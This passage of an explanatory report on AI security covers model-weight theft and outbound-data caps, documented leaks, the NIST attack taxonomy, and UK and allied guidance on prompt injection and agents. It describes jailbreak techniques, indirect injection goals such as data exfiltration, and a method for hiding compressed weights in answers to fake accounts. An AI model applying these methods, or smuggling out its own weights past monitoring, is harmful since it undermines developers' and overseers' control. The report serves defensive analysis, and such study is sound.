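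A cap on outbound data limits how much an attacker can steal over the network, however they got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. The cap can be low because text takes up little space. Ten pages take up about 30 kilobytes, so 50 GB a day would be enough to send ten pages each to nearly 1.7 million people. If each person also received a 1.5-megabyte image, the same allowance would serve only about 33,000.

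RAND proposes much tighter limits at SL4, where hardware such as a deliberately slow cable would restrict all outgoing data to a small share of the model's size, for example 5% a year. For a 2-terabyte model that is 100 GB a year, or 274 megabytes a day, enough to send about 9,000 people ten pages each. This might suit a single server but not a data centre with millions of customers. RAND allows a company to apply the limit to either one, but an attacker who controlled many separately capped servers could take a different part of the model from each.

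The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such caps, which some considered extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing answers before they leave the protected area, which would let a company lower the cap without sending customers less text. In its most extreme design, the strongest model only answers narrow questions from a weaker model, which writes the customer's full reply outside that area.

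### What a cap does not stop

A thief can also compress the model. Companies commonly run models with weights rounded from 16 bits to 4, which makes the file a quarter of the size and usually reduces performance only slightly. The table shows how much less time it would take to steal smaller copies of the trillion-parameter model.

| Copy | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 50 GB a day | At 100 GB a year |
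|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 40 days | 20 years |
| 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 10 days | 5 years |
| 1 bit per weight | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 2.5 days | 15 months |

RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a stolen copy needs at most a tenth of the space the model takes up in memory. On that assumption, a 5% limit for the example model would be 10 GB a year, and even the 1-bit copy would take more than 12 years to steal.

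The 1-bit row comes from an idea tested in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary compression must produce a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a short list of typical patterns. They then retrained the damaged model on ordinary text, using about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A small model, Qwen2-1.5B, shrank to 1.15 bits per weight, and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

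Results were much weaker for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, whose score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, though Brown and colleagues retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. Their figure of 100-fold compression relies on Llama-3-70B, for which they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not test what the model could still do. Nobody has shown that a leading model would remain capable after such compression, so the 1-bit row is a reasonable worst case for planning a cap but is not established.

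Brown and colleagues also calculated how long a theft would take if the defender inspected all outgoing traffic. The thief, who already controls the server, has to hide pieces of the model inside ordinary-looking answers to fake customer accounts. The time in days is:

*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the model's size in bits and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of fake accounts, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. For a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, the estimate assumes up to 200,000 fake accounts and a tenth of each answer available for hidden data. If each account received ten pages of text a day, stealing the uncompressed model would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the model to one thirty-second of its size would cut this to about 188 days.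 If each account also received an image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than four days with it.

They assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which gives the thief a 0.25% chance of finishing the 6,000-day theft and an 83% chance of finishing the 188-day one. These results depend heavily on the low detection rate. Two hundred thousand accounts all receiving hidden data might attract attention much sooner, and the formula does not allow for that.

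Brown and colleagues tried three defences. Training a model to be harder to compress increased the size of the compressed copy by only 3–10%. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together, but this failed because an attacker could mathematically undo much of the rearrangement. A hidden watermark that recorded where and when a copy was in use survived later retraining, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark could help the owner identify a stolen model and find the machine it came from, but it can't prevent the theft.

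A network cap also does not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk, a route that Brown and colleagues excluded from their calculation. The example model would fit on a portable drive. RAND's defences against this include disabling USB ports, banning devices from the area and, at SL5, allowing data out only on storage media too small to hold a hundredth of the weights. A cap does not prevent distillation either, since that needs only the model's ordinary answers.

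### Thefts and leaks on record

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its Llama model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. RAND counts these as one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer, since both companies had given copies to outsiders.

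The best-known criminal case involves trade secrets rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential files about the company's AI chips and the systems that connect them into supercomputers. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the material into a notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. US prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The case shows that an insider can take valuable AI secrets from a well-defended company, but documents are tiny compared with weights, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped this theft.

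By December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. In the closest recent incident at Anthropic, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to run models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

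The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. State hackers often remain in a network undetected for years. Many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who wanted to use a model quietly would have no reason to publish it, so the victim might never find out.

### What a stolen model is worth

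Anyone can legally download a model that is nearly as good as the best closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. If stealing a closed model gives a thief only a four-month lead, spending 40 days copying the weights uses up a third of it.

Other estimates of the lag vary. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which compares models by a benchmark score called the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, shows the lag falling from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months. But *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found open models 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so scores on them may make open models look closer than they are.

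The short lag matters most for ordinary criminals, who have little reason to steal a better model if an open one can already do what they want. A rival state may value even a few months' lead, or want to study the leading model to improve its own. Theft is also more attractive when the target model has an ability that no open model has yet, such as a new level of skill at finding software flaws.

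Comparisons with public models also understate what a thief could gain from a company's internal systems. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking abilities, but sells Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights plus classifiers that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would get Mythos 5 without those classifiers. The blogger who summarised the August risk report thinks some open models are equally capable, which would make such a theft pointless, but gives no measurements.

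Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as other ways of copying a model become harder. Stricter identity checks and defences against distillation make it more difficult to copy a model by training on its answers, so a determined rival may try to steal the weights instead. If open-weight developers have depended on distillation to stay close to the leading developers, these defences could also leave them further behind and make a stolen model more valuable.

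Once a developer has published a model's weights, their theft is no longer a threat, and RAND sees no value in protecting individual copies. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, this applies to most of the leading publicly known Chinese models.

### What strict security costs

Security measures can slow research because researchers constantly work with the weights. Popular tools for debugging a model or studying its internal workings need full access to the weights, which RAND's SL3 would allow only on an isolated network. RAND suggests that at most 100 people be allowed to run their own code on the weights, with limits on what they can take out, that at most 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and that at most 20 be able to make copies. Some of its experts wanted to restrict access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

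At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights would have to wait at least 24 hours for review, and the security team could veto decisions about products and working methods. These measures were the most controversial among RAND's experts because they would reduce productivity and hinder collaboration.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is a rare account of the work one company set aside to strengthen its defences. In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort, partly because it thought its new Mythos model would attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Among other changes, the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights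 or customer data and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

Anthropic did not estimate how far this delayed its research, and the work also served purposes other than preventing theft. But a few months of reduced effort is comparable to the best closed models' lead over open ones, so a company that tightens security when its competitors do not may give up much of the advantage it is trying to protect. The SL5 Task Force is developing prototypes to turn RAND's highest security level into a standard that companies could adopt.

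## The NIST classification of attacks on AI

Like RAND's security levels, the US government's most detailed classification of attacks on AI is advisory. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2025 as AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It covers attacks that exploit the way AI models learn from data.

NIST released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them, according to NIST (2026). It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace the older term. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. Some agencies still use "AI", according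 to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The category names below come from the March 2025 edition, which remains the latest final version.

### Goals, access and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, such as a program that recognises road signs, from generative AI, which produces text or images. They then divide attacks into those that happen during training and those that happen after deployment. Prompt injection, jailbreaks and model extraction all happen after deployment.

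For generative AI, they list four goals an attacker might have:

- In an "availability breakdown", the attacker stops other people from getting timely and consistent use of the system.
- In an "integrity violation", the attacker makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it is for.
- In a "privacy compromise", the attacker obtains restricted information, which can be personal data or details of the model itself.
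- In "misuse enablement", the attacker gets around technical restrictions that the owner placed on the system's use.

The first three correspond to availability, integrity and confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues call the third "privacy", following usage in the field, so a company's secret weights count as private information. The fourth has no counterpart in traditional information security. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon may take no secrets and leave the service unchanged for everyone else. Under the traditional categories, this counts only as a breach of the integrity of the model's behaviour, which leaves out the attacker's purpose.

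Attackers also differ in what they can control. With "query access", they can send requests to the model. With "resource control", they can change documents or web pages that the system will read. With "training data control", they can change the data the model learns from, and with "model control", they can change its weights. The amount of information returned through query access varies. Carlini and colleagues' extraction attack, for example, needed probabilities as well as text.

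The last criterion is how much the attacker knows about the system. A "white-box" attacker knows everything, a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing, and a "gray-box" attacker is in between. Vassilev and colleagues count attackers who know the defences as white-box, which would include the adaptive attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Ma and colleagues' attacker, who saw only how often each injection worked, was close to black-box. Two success rates for the same defence are therefore hard to compare unless both tests gave the attacker similar knowledge.

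| Attack | NIST category | Goals | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | "Prompt Injection" (NISTAML.018) | Misuse | Query access |
| Direct prompt injection | "Prompt Injection" (NISTAML.018) | Any of the four | Query access |
| Indirect prompt injection | "Indirect Prompt Injection" (NISTAML.015) | Availability, integrity, privacy | Resource control |
| Model extraction | "Model Extraction" (NISTAML.031) | Privacy | Query access |
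| Weight theft by break-in | None | – | – |

### Direct prompting attacks

Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompting attack" for any attack by the system's main user. A direct prompt injection is one in which the user's text overrides more trusted instructions, such as the system prompt. A jailbreak is one meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. This comes close to Willison's distinction between the two, but the report uses the terms inconsistently. The index labels all direct prompting attacks "Prompt Injection", so a count of cases under NISTAML.018 will mix jailbreaks with injections. The chapter on indirect injection also lists jailbreaking as a technique, although the glossary limits the term to direct attacks.

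The document gives two reasons why handwritten jailbreaks work. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and the attacker writes a prompt that makes these aims conflict. The prompt might tell the model to begin its answer by agreeing, forbid the usual wording of a refusal, or assign the model a character who would never refuse.

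The second reason is "mismatched generalization". A model learns its abilities from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers. It may understand a request in an unusual encoding or a less common language without having learned to refuse it in that form. More varied safety training could narrow this gap but would not remove the conflict between obeying and refusing.

Attackers can also use models to write jailbreaks and judge the results. Some jailbreaks that researchers develop on models with public weights also work on closed models, so keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection.

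### Indirect prompt injection

Like David C, Vassilev and colleagues trace indirect prompt injection to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They sort these attacks by goal. An attacker can reduce availability by ordering the model to do a long task before it answers, forbidding it to use a certain tool, or changing its output so that other software cannot process it. Integrity attacks include producing false summaries and hijacking agents.

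The index has two specific entries for privacy. "Compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039) covers an assistant that sends out data from a mailbox or another source it can reach. "Leaking information from user interactions" (NISTAML.036) covers an assistant that persuades its user to reveal information and then passes it on.

Vassilev and colleagues warn that no current defence gives full protection, and suggest designing systems on the assumption that injection is possible. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports a related approach, in which organisations continuously monitor and update the security of AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems showed that some true mathematical statements cannot be proved within a given system.

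### Model extraction and weight theft

Vassilev and colleagues describe three methods of model extraction: calculating the model's weights from its answers, using machine learning to choose the most informative queries, and measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as electromagnetic emissions.

The NIST report cites research showing that extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent one is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Model owners are still at risk, because Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of commercial models, and someone distilling a model needs only a student model good enough to use or sell.

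Owners can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around both measures, as the resellers' networks of fraudulent Claude accounts did. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model reveals about any one training record, does not help because it protects the training data, not the model.

The NIST classification has no category for stealing a model's weights through a break-in. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers that run AI to traditional cybersecurity classifications. That is reasonable, since most of the routes on RAND's list also work against other targets. But a company that used the NIST index as a checklist of threats to its model would miss this threat, the only one that gives an outsider a complete copy.

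### EchoLeak in the NIST scheme

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's office assistant, was an indirect prompt injection that used resource control to achieve a privacy compromise. The closest NIST entry is "Compromising connected resources", since the data came from the employee's mail and files.

EchoLeak's method of sending data out fits the NIST scheme less neatly. Vassilev and colleagues discuss sending data out through automatically loaded images under "Leaking information from user interactions", an entry that otherwise concerns what users tell the model. EchoLeak used an image this way but took its data from connected sources, so it belongs partly under this entry and partly under the one that covers such sources. The email also told Copilot not to cite it, and the document gives hiding a source as an example of an integrity attack. The scheme allows an attack to have several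 goals, so it avoids the choice NIST and Microsoft had to make in their severity scores about whether EchoLeak affected integrity.

The NIST scheme does not cover the weaknesses in Copilot's link filter and the Teams service, because both are ordinary software flaws. An analyst who recorded only the NIST category would know how the attacker influenced the model but not what Microsoft could most easily fix.

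### The Claude campaigns in the NIST scheme

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported against Claude fit the NIST classification less well. The nearest category is "Model Extraction", in which an attacker who can query a model but knows little about it aims to compromise privacy. But Vassilev and colleagues define extraction as revealing a model's architecture or parameters, and distillation reveals neither. They also describe extraction as often a step towards other attacks, which become stronger once the attacker knows the weights, whereas the companies Anthropic accused wanted the model's abilities themselves.

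The index is also hard to apply to Claude, a generative model, because it lists model extraction only under predictive AI. The chapter on generative AI does discuss extraction, so the omission may be an oversight. A June 2025 note on the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues acknowledges an error on the first page of the index, but the omission is on the second page, in the list of privacy attacks on generative AI.

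The glossary's definition of "prompt extraction" fits some parts of the campaigns better, because it covers any information in a model's context that users would not normally see, which would include Claude's encrypted reasoning. "Misuse enablement" fits the rest poorly, because it requires the attacker to get around technical restrictions, such as trained refusals, whereas distillers mostly asked ordinary questions in breach of a contract.

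The scheme does not cover SenseTime's purchases of recorded conversations, because they required none of the four kinds of access. The resellers relied on false identities and stolen account keys, which again belong to traditional cybersecurity. To cover these campaigns, a regulator would need a definition based on how a model's answers are used, because the accused companies obtained those answers in too many ways for a definition based on access.

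### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Companies also use two non-government classifications. OWASP ranks the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is still first on its latest list, even though known incidents are limited, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026). The ranking is a guide to what developers should worry about and does not measure how often attackers succeed.

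OWASP's 2023 list had a separate entry for model theft. The 2025 list moved extraction into "Unbounded Consumption", which also covers users who run up huge bills or overload a service. That grouping makes sense for a developer setting query limits, but it hides the difference between losing money and losing a model. Another 2025 entry, "Improper Output Handling", covers software that uses a model's output without enough checking. The link that Copilot's filter missed fits this entry, but the NIST scheme leaves it out.

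MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of methods for attacking AI, arranged by stage of attack. It has separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks, and the methods it lists for taking data out include extraction through queries and theft by conventional hacking. An analyst can record an incident as a series of steps, which describes a multi-step attack like EchoLeak better than a single category does. ATLAS is therefore more useful for reconstructing an attack, while the NIST scheme is more useful for comparing attackers' goals and access.

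### The Cyber AI Profile

AI 100-2 covers AI only as a target. NIST covers AI's other roles in a separate preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published on 16 December 2025. The draft applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, to three overlapping areas that NIST labels "Secure", "Defend" and "Thwart".

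| Focus area | Role of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure: protecting AI systems | Target | Stopping an email from hijacking an assistant |
| Defend: using AI for cyber defence | Defender's tool | Using a model to search network records for signs of a break-in |
| Thwart: resisting attacks made with AI | Attacker's tool | Preparing staff for convincing AI-written phishing emails |

These areas match the three roles the National Academies describe. An organisation may need some areas but not others. For example, a clinic with no AI of its own still has to resist attacks by criminals who use AI.

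The areas overlap when one system has two roles. A model that screens incoming email for phishing is a defensive tool, but it is also a target for prompt injection because it reads text from strangers.

The Profile can also cover weight theft, since weights are part of an AI system whether a thief extracts them through queries or logs in with a stolen password. The Framework it is based on lists desired outcomes, and each organisation chooses its own measures. One outcome is protecting stored data, which would apply to weights. Another is limiting each account to the permissions it needs, which would reduce the damage from a hijacked agent.

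NIST accepted comments on the draft until 30 January 2026 and discussed it at a January workshop, which Megas, Cuthill and colleagues summarise in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. Three online working sessions followed in April and May. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page in mid-November, the agency was still reviewing comments. The page, renamed to follow the president's order, listed no later draft.

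### Tests and controls for agents

NIST has also tested how easily attackers can hijack agents. In January 2025, staff at its AI Safety Institute described tests on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues later used. Working with the British institute's testers, they developed new injections on some of the office tasks and tried them on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%.

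They also added more harmful goals, including making the agent run an attacker's program, copy large amounts of a user's data and send phishing emails. They repeated each attack 25 times because a model can respond differently to the same text. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt, but 80% of attacks worked at least once in 25. The remaining 20% must have been much harder, since 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance of success would almost never all fail. A test that uses old attacks and tries each case once can therefore make an agent look far safer than it is.

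In January 2026, the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked the public for information on securing agents. It asked about indirect prompt injection, models tampered with during training, and agents that cause harm without any attacker, for example by pursuing a goal in a way their developer did not intend. This last problem fits neither the target nor the tool category, because both assume an attacker.

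NIST's planned control overlays would give organisations more specific instructions. NIST's large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers matters such as access permissions and the flow of information between systems. An overlay selects the controls that matter in a particular situation and adapts them. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI.

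None of these documents binds a private company by itself. Vassilev and colleagues state that their guidance is voluntary and creates no legal requirement or defence. A law or contract can make NIST texts compulsory, as defence contracts do with some of its older security standards. The overlays may be the easiest to make binding, because NIST is building them on a catalogue that federal agencies already have to use. Even without a new law, regulators may use the Profile as a benchmark when they judge whether a company took enough care, according to KPMG (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on compliance.

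## The United Kingdom and its allies: a weakness to be managed, not fixed

NIST's classification sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, has focused on whether anyone can fix the weakness behind prompt injection. In a post of 8 December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that developers can reduce the risk but should not expect to remove it.

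An earlier NCSC post, quoted by Professional Security, defined prompt injection differently, as a user creating an input designed to make a model behave in an unintended way. That includes jailbreaks but leaves out instructions in a stranger's email, because the stranger is not a user. David C defines prompt injection as developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content in one prompt, then treating the model's answer as if the two had stayed separate. This definition is close to Willison's and attributes the problem to how developers build the software.

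### Why SQL injection has a complete fix

David C wrote the post because many security specialists who know websites well assume that prompt injection is SQL injection in a new setting and expect a similar fix.

If a website that looks up customers by surname pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, the visitor can add a second command and the database will run both.

The fix is called a parameterised query. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database works out what the command does before it puts the visitor's text into the slot as a value. If a visitor types a command, the database just searches for a customer with that text as a surname. Nothing the visitor types can turn the value into a command, so the programmer doesn't have to recognise attacks.

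David C sees the same confusion of data with instructions in two other old problems, cross-site scripting (which makes a web page run an attacker's code) and buffer overflows. In each case the computer already processes data and instructions differently, so a fix can enforce the difference.

### Why a language model has no equivalent

In David C's example of the recruiter's system, the request to score a CV is the instruction, and the CV, with its hidden order to approve the application, is the data. In SQL, a developer could put the CV in a slot reserved for data, but a language model has no such slot. The software can put labels around the CV, but they are more text in the same sequence.

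The model uses that whole sequence to predict the next token. The recruiter's instruction makes a low score for a weak CV more likely, and the candidate's hidden instruction makes an approval more likely. Which instruction has more influence depends on the model's training and the exact wording, so a candidate who fails with one wording can try another.

David C objects that filters, training and marking all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. The post links to Nasr and colleagues' paper, in which most such defences failed.

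### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions to do something for a user who lacks them. Suppose a print service can open every file on an office network. An employee who can't open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does so because it checks its own permissions instead of the employee's. A programmer can fix this by making the service check the permissions of whoever sent the request.

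That fix depends on knowing who made the request. When an AI assistant tries to send an email, it may be acting on the user's words, a stranger's or both, and the model cannot reliably identify which. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

David C writes in some places that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection, but in another treats the risk as impossible to eliminate. The argument supports only the weaker claim. The lack of a built-in boundary explains why developers can't guarantee that a model will ignore an injection, but it doesn't prove that training can't make failures rare. When Ma and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 without any added defence, adaptive attacks succeeded in only 1.8% of cases. That rate might be acceptable for an assistant that summarises the news, but it is far too high for one that approves payments.

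Whoever deploys the system has to judge whether its security can tolerate the remaining risk. If it cannot, David C advises, the system may not be a good use for a language model. This is unusual advice for a security flaw, since the normal response is to install a patch and keep using the system.

David C also fears that prompt injection will follow the course of SQL injection. Specialists described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when websites depended on databases and few were protected. A decade of breaches led to safer default settings, and the flaw is now rare in websites. Companies are now adding generative AI to most of their applications in the same way. If David C is right that prompt injection can't be fixed, a wave of breaches would be harder to end, because developers would have no equivalent of the parameterised query to make the default.

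### Four groups of measures

David C's first group of measures aims to raise awareness. Many courses on building AI systems cover prompt injection, but some still do not. Security teams and the managers responsible for the risk also need to know that no product can remove it.

The second group, secure design, matters most for systems that can use tools. David C wants developers to focus more on limiting what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model. Ordinary software should enforce these limits deterministically, giving the same result every time.

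The third group makes attacks harder. Microsoft researchers found that marking outside content as data helps somewhat. Even simple tags around it can help. David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Buyers should also be wary of any product whose vendor promises to "stop" prompt injection.

The last group of measures is monitoring. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, and every tool call. Attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning. Monitoring works less well when attackers can practise elsewhere, as Adnan Khan did on a copy of Cline's code.

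### Dropping the system's privileges

For secure design, David C recommends a rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, the system's privileges should drop to that person's.

The rule would have stopped EchoLeak. The stranger who sent the email had no right to read the company's files. If Copilot had dropped to the stranger's privileges when it retrieved the email, it could not have worked with internal documents at the same time and would have had nothing to leak. Cline's agent also broke the rule, because it read reports that anyone could submit while it could run commands.

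This rule depends on what the writer is allowed to do, not on whether the writer is trustworthy. The developer who received Alibaba Cloud's hidden instructions was a customer with reason to trust the company. But Alibaba Cloud had no right to read the agent's other instructions, so an agent that followed the rule could not have sent them.

Applied strictly, the rule would prohibit many tasks people want agents to do. A company that sends a bill has no right to move money out of the customer's account, so an agent that had read the bill could not pay it. The developer could have a person approve the payment, or have one component read the bill and another pay it. With two components, a false account number could still pass from the first to the second.

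The software also has to identify who wrote each passage, but a colleague may forward a stranger's message or paste part of a web page into a shared document. To be safe, the system would have to limit its privileges to those of the least trusted contributor, whom it may be unable to identify.

### Do limits outside the model answer the argument?

David C cites two papers on secure design: the one that introduced CaMeL and the later *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Both describe mechanisms outside the model that separate commands from data. This might seem to contradict the claim that the two cannot be separated.

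The comparison with SQL is partly valid. CaMeL settles the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted text, which gives the same kind of guarantee as a parameterised query. An organisation that can work within CaMeL's limits therefore has a firm boundary around the agent's actions, and David C's pessimism is too broad if it extends to whole systems.

But the boundary is in the software around the models. The model that reads the untrusted text is as confusable as before and can still return a false answer. The designs therefore support David C's view of language models and are examples of the deterministic limits the post recommends.

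In the CV example, the recruiter's system only gives a score, so a fixed plan would be to read the CV and return a number. The hidden text would not change that plan, but it could still change the number. The developer could score each CV separately, so that one candidate can't lower another's score, and have a person read the highest-scoring CVs. Removing text that people can't see would defeat this trick, but the candidate could put the instruction in visible text instead. These measures limit the damage, but a candidate could still manipulate their own score.

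The two fixes also differ in how much they limit what a system can do. A website with parameterised queries can do everything it did before, whereas agents completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL in Ma and colleagues' tests. This is partly because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the items on a to-do list. Database programmers lose nothing by forbidding the equivalent, because no website needs to run a customer's surname as a command.

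### The British code and the ETSI standard

David C aligned the four groups of measures with a technical standard that began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The government published the code on 31 January 2025, after a consultation in which 80% of respondents endorsed its plan. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but it is voluntary, so even the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

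The UK government then submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard, and promised to update the code to match that standard, according to its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025). ETSI published the standard, TS 104 223, in April 2025 as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal, and ETSI breaks them down into 72 items that an organisation can track.

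On 8 December 2025, the day David C's post appeared, ETSI adopted a successor with the same title, EN 304 223, as a full European Standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The provisions discussed here have the same wording in both versions.

David C does not match individual measures to provisions, but these are the closest.

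| David C's measure | Closest provision in the ETSI standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Include AI security in staff training and keep the training up to date | Required |
| Secure design | Give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess their risks | Required |
| Making attacks harder | Check and clean data and inputs when designing the model | Required |
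| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Required |
| Monitoring | Analyse the logs for breaches and unexpected behaviour | Recommended |

The standard's provision on permissions is weaker than the rule about dropping privileges. An assistant that searches and sends email would satisfy the provision, because it needs permission to do both. Under the rule, it would lose those permissions as soon as it read a stranger's message.

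ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection only in the introduction, as one reason AI needs its own security standard. The provision on analysing threats names three other attacks: data poisoning (tampering with training data), model inversion (working out sensitive facts about that data from the model's answers) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in it). All three concern training data, which neither EchoLeak nor the Cline attack involved.

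A broader provision does cover prompt injection. It requires developers and the organisations that deploy AI systems to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which ETSI defines as attempts to make a model produce errors or unintended results through specially crafted inputs. If David C is right, nobody can promise that a language model will withstand such attacks. The requirement is more workable if it means that the whole system must withstand an attack, even when the model does not. ETSI also accepts that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after an organisation has applied its controls.

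The standard also requires a developer to tell the organisations that deploy its system about threats the developer can't resolve, and those organisations have to tell the system's users. A company that followed the standard and sold an assistant that reads email would therefore have to make sure its customers' employees heard about prompt injection.

### What the standard requires for weights

The British code and both ETSI versions have the same single sentence on protecting weights. It requires developers to give "proportionate" protection to any weights or training data that might be confidential. None of the three documents defines "proportionate" or sets out levels of protection. A company could therefore claim to comply at RAND's SL2, which should stop most professional hackers, or at SL4, which should stop most operations by leading states.

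That sentence applies only to developers. An organisation that runs someone else's confidential model has a more general duty to track and secure its assets. The difference matters because an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model.

Other provisions help indirectly. Developers and the organisations that deploy models have to control access to the models and securely delete the relevant data when they retire a model. Developers also have to publish cryptographic hashes (short codes calculated from a file) for any model components they share. A recipient can use a hash to check that nobody has altered the file, but it doesn't keep the file secret.

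ETSI's requirements against model extraction are slightly more specific. A developer who gives outsiders access to a model has to apply controls against attacks through that access, such as rate limits that make the model harder to reverse engineer. Developers should also check that a model's answers don't let users work out its non-public aspects. Rate limits would have done little against the 2026 distillation campaigns, which spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

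### The joint guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It wrote the guidance with agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the UK's NCSC, the US agencies CISA and NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada and New Zealand. The guidance divides the risks of AI agents into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario.

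| Category | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to it and uses that access to approve payments. |
| Design and configuration | A customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker who controls an outside scheduling component exploits the old approvals to reach customer accounts. |
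| Behaviour | An employee asks an agent that installs software updates to delete the firewall's logs as well, and it does. |
| Structure | Several agents hand tasks to one another until the system is overloaded. One of them then chooses a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. |
| Accountability | A payment goes wrong after several agents have each made part of the decision, and nobody can tell which one caused the error. |

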